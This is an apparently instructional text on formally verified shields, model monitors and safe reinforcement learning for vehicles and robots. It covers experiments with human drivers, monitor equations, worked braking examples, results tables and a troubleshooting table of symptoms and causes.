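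### Testing assumptions about people

The experiments in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* show how an assumption can fail even though the theorem is correct. They use three main driving tasks in which the robot and humans compete to reach their goals: merging where two lanes join, crossing a junction that a human is crossing from a different direction, and turning left across the path of human drivers.

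The paper compares three controllers:

- An aggressive controller drives straight to its goal as fast as possible and ignores people.
- A hand-built planner receives a reward for progress and a large penalty for collisions. It predicts that people will keep their current velocity.
- The third controller is the aggressive one with the shield.

The simulated people follow a *social force model*, in which virtual forces push them towards their goal and away from the robot, walls and each other. Each result is an average over 100 simulations. The researchers asked the 18 real people at the keyboard to put safety first but strongly encouraged them to reach their goal before the robot.

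| Controller | Unsafe runs, simulated people | Unsafe runs, real people | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Very many | Many | Shortest |
| Hand-built planner | Fewer, but not zero | Fewest | Longest |
| Aggressive with shield | None | Somewhat more than the planner | Much shorter than the planner's |

With simulated people, the shield slowed the aggressive controller only a little. In another simulated task, the robot drove on a highway while a person merged from a ramp, and its backup action was to pull over to the right-most lane. The robot was again always safe and much faster than the planner.

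The perfect record with simulated people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the shield on the same simulated people until there were no crashes. The shield failed the independent test with real drivers, although the paper presents these results under the heading that the method "ensures safety for real humans".

The theorem covers only runs that satisfy its assumptions, so the unsafe runs don't refute it. Either an assumption was false in those runs or the code does not implement what the theorem describes. The assumptions about people are the most likely to have failed, since someone racing a robot may accept a small risk of a crash or brake too late.

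Recordings of the unsafe runs can help tell these explanations apart. The reviewer finds the last recoverable state before each crash and looks at what the person did next. If the person took only actions from the backup set until the crash, the model or the code must be wrong, because the proof covers this case. If the person took any other action, they probably broke an assumption.

The paper suggests more conservative settings, tuned on data from real drivers. These settings would need to be tested with people whose data was not used in the tuning.

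### Monitoring the model in operation

Even a well-tested assumption can fail later. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to check during operation whether the proof still applies. It derives a *model monitor*, a formula that compares each observed transition with the model.

KeYmaera X starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one". It would take too long to evaluate this directly while the machine is running, so the prover simplifies it beforehand. It discards the parts that are always true and turns the rest into plain arithmetic. For the program-logic model of the braking example, suppose the car held its speed for t seconds. If v and gap are the values before that and v⁺ and gap⁺ the values after, the monitor checks that

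**v⁺ = v, gap⁺ = gap − vt, 0 ≤ t ≤ T and gap ≥ vT + v²/(2B).**

The first two conditions come from the car's motion, the third from the length of the control cycle and the last from the rule for holding speed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the run starts in a permitted state and every observed transition passes, the system is safe at the latest observation. This connects the proof to the run in progress but does not establish that other runs are safe.

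The equations above are too strict for a real car, because measured values never match a prediction exactly. A monitor for this idealised model would trigger the fallback all the time. The designer can include the expected sensor errors and disturbances in the model, or check a looser inequality that is enough for the proof, as Bohrer and colleagues do.

Monitoring the safety condition is too late, because the car has already crashed by the time the gap is negative. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, because the fallback has no guarantee once the car has left the invariant set.

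### Why detection may come too late

A model monitor detects a mismatch only after it has happened. Suppose the car holds its speed at 12 m/s when it is 36 metres from the barrier, the smallest gap at which the program-logic model permits this. The road slopes slightly downhill, which the model does not include, and the car gains 0.5 m/s during the next second. The monitor detects this immediately, but the car is by then 23.75 metres from the barrier and travelling at 12.5 m/s. With the weakest permitted braking it needs 26 metres to stop, so it hits the barrier at 3.7 m/s.

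Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether the system would stay in the invariant set despite a deviation of limited size. If the car may gain up to 0.5 m/s per second, this monitor lets it hold its speed only at gaps of at least 38.3 metres. The designer has to know the limit on the deviation, and the check covers only one control cycle. If the same slope also reduces braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop from 12.5 m/s but has only 26, so it still crashes.

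The shield of Bohrer and colleagues has the same limitation. Its fallback is provably safe when the policy proposes a forbidden action, but when the surroundings depart from the model, the software raises an alarm and leaves any recovery to unverified code. In simulation, the monitor detected large disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously. Bohrer and colleagues write that the fallback kept the robot safe in these cases, but the caption of their plot describes collisions caused by the environment.

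### Learning after a mismatch

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer propose *justified speculative control*. As long as the latest transition fits the model, the learning program may choose only actions proven safe. After a mismatch, it may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. In one version, the program is then rewarded for returning the system to states where the model fits.

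Their safety theorem covers only accurately modelled environments. They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another one, and then evaluated each trained policy from 12,848 start states. In half of the tests, the simulator shifted the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model did not allow for. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

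| Environment | Training method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With shifts | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With shifts | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes even when the model was slightly wrong. However, the policy lost the car in front from 96 per cent of the start states, so it was safe but not useful. The reward for returning to the modelled region helped a little. When shifts occurred with a probability of 50 per cent, it reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34.

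Letting a controller choose any action is hard to justify for a fast car. Even if the brakes are weaker than the model allows, braking is still better than accelerating. A fixed best-effort fallback seems preferable wherever one exists.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) keep a guarantee by starting with several verified models. The program takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. Suppose the car in the braking example has one model for dry roads, with braking of 3 to 5 m/s², and one for ice, with 2 to 2.5 m/s². With both models, it may keep driving at 12 m/s only if the gap is at least 48 metres. If a short brake test then measures 4 m/s², the car discards the ice model and the minimum gap falls to 36 metres.

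The theorem guarantees safety if one of the initial models is accurate for the whole run. A road that is dry at first and icy later violates this condition, and the car will have discarded the ice model by the time it needs it. Another version of the program also chooses actions that help it rule out models. This version eventually keeps only the accurate model if, in every state, each wrong model can be ruled out by some safe action.

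In a car-following simulation where an unknown factor distorted the acceleration, the method avoided all safety violations. Over 1,000 training runs, it had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control. The researchers translated the monitors into the simulation's code by hand, so the fourth check in the list above would also apply.

If observations contradict every model, no guarantee remains. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, suggest using an unverified model as a last resort. The published pseudocode needs an explicit rule for this case, because it permits any action that is safe according to every remaining model. When no models remain, it therefore permits every action.

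### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The shield intervenes almost constantly | The model's sets are too wide, the backup is too weak, or a monitor demands an exact match with an idealised model |
| The shield never intervenes | The policy is already cautious, the assumptions leave the shield nothing to do, or the shield is not connected |
| The car brakes for no visible reason | The policy makes harmless requests that the proof assumed it would never make |
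| The shield reacts only when a crash is unavoidable | The check does not look far enough ahead, or the proof let the obstacle move out of the way |
| Many transitions fall outside the model | The model does not fit the operating conditions |
| A few isolated transitions fall outside the model | A component fault, a wrong sensor reading or a sudden change such as ice |
| A crash occurs without an alarm | A constant sensor error, an assumption that nobody monitors, or a difference between proof and code |
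| Runs are safe in simulation but not with people | The designer fitted the assumptions to simulated people |
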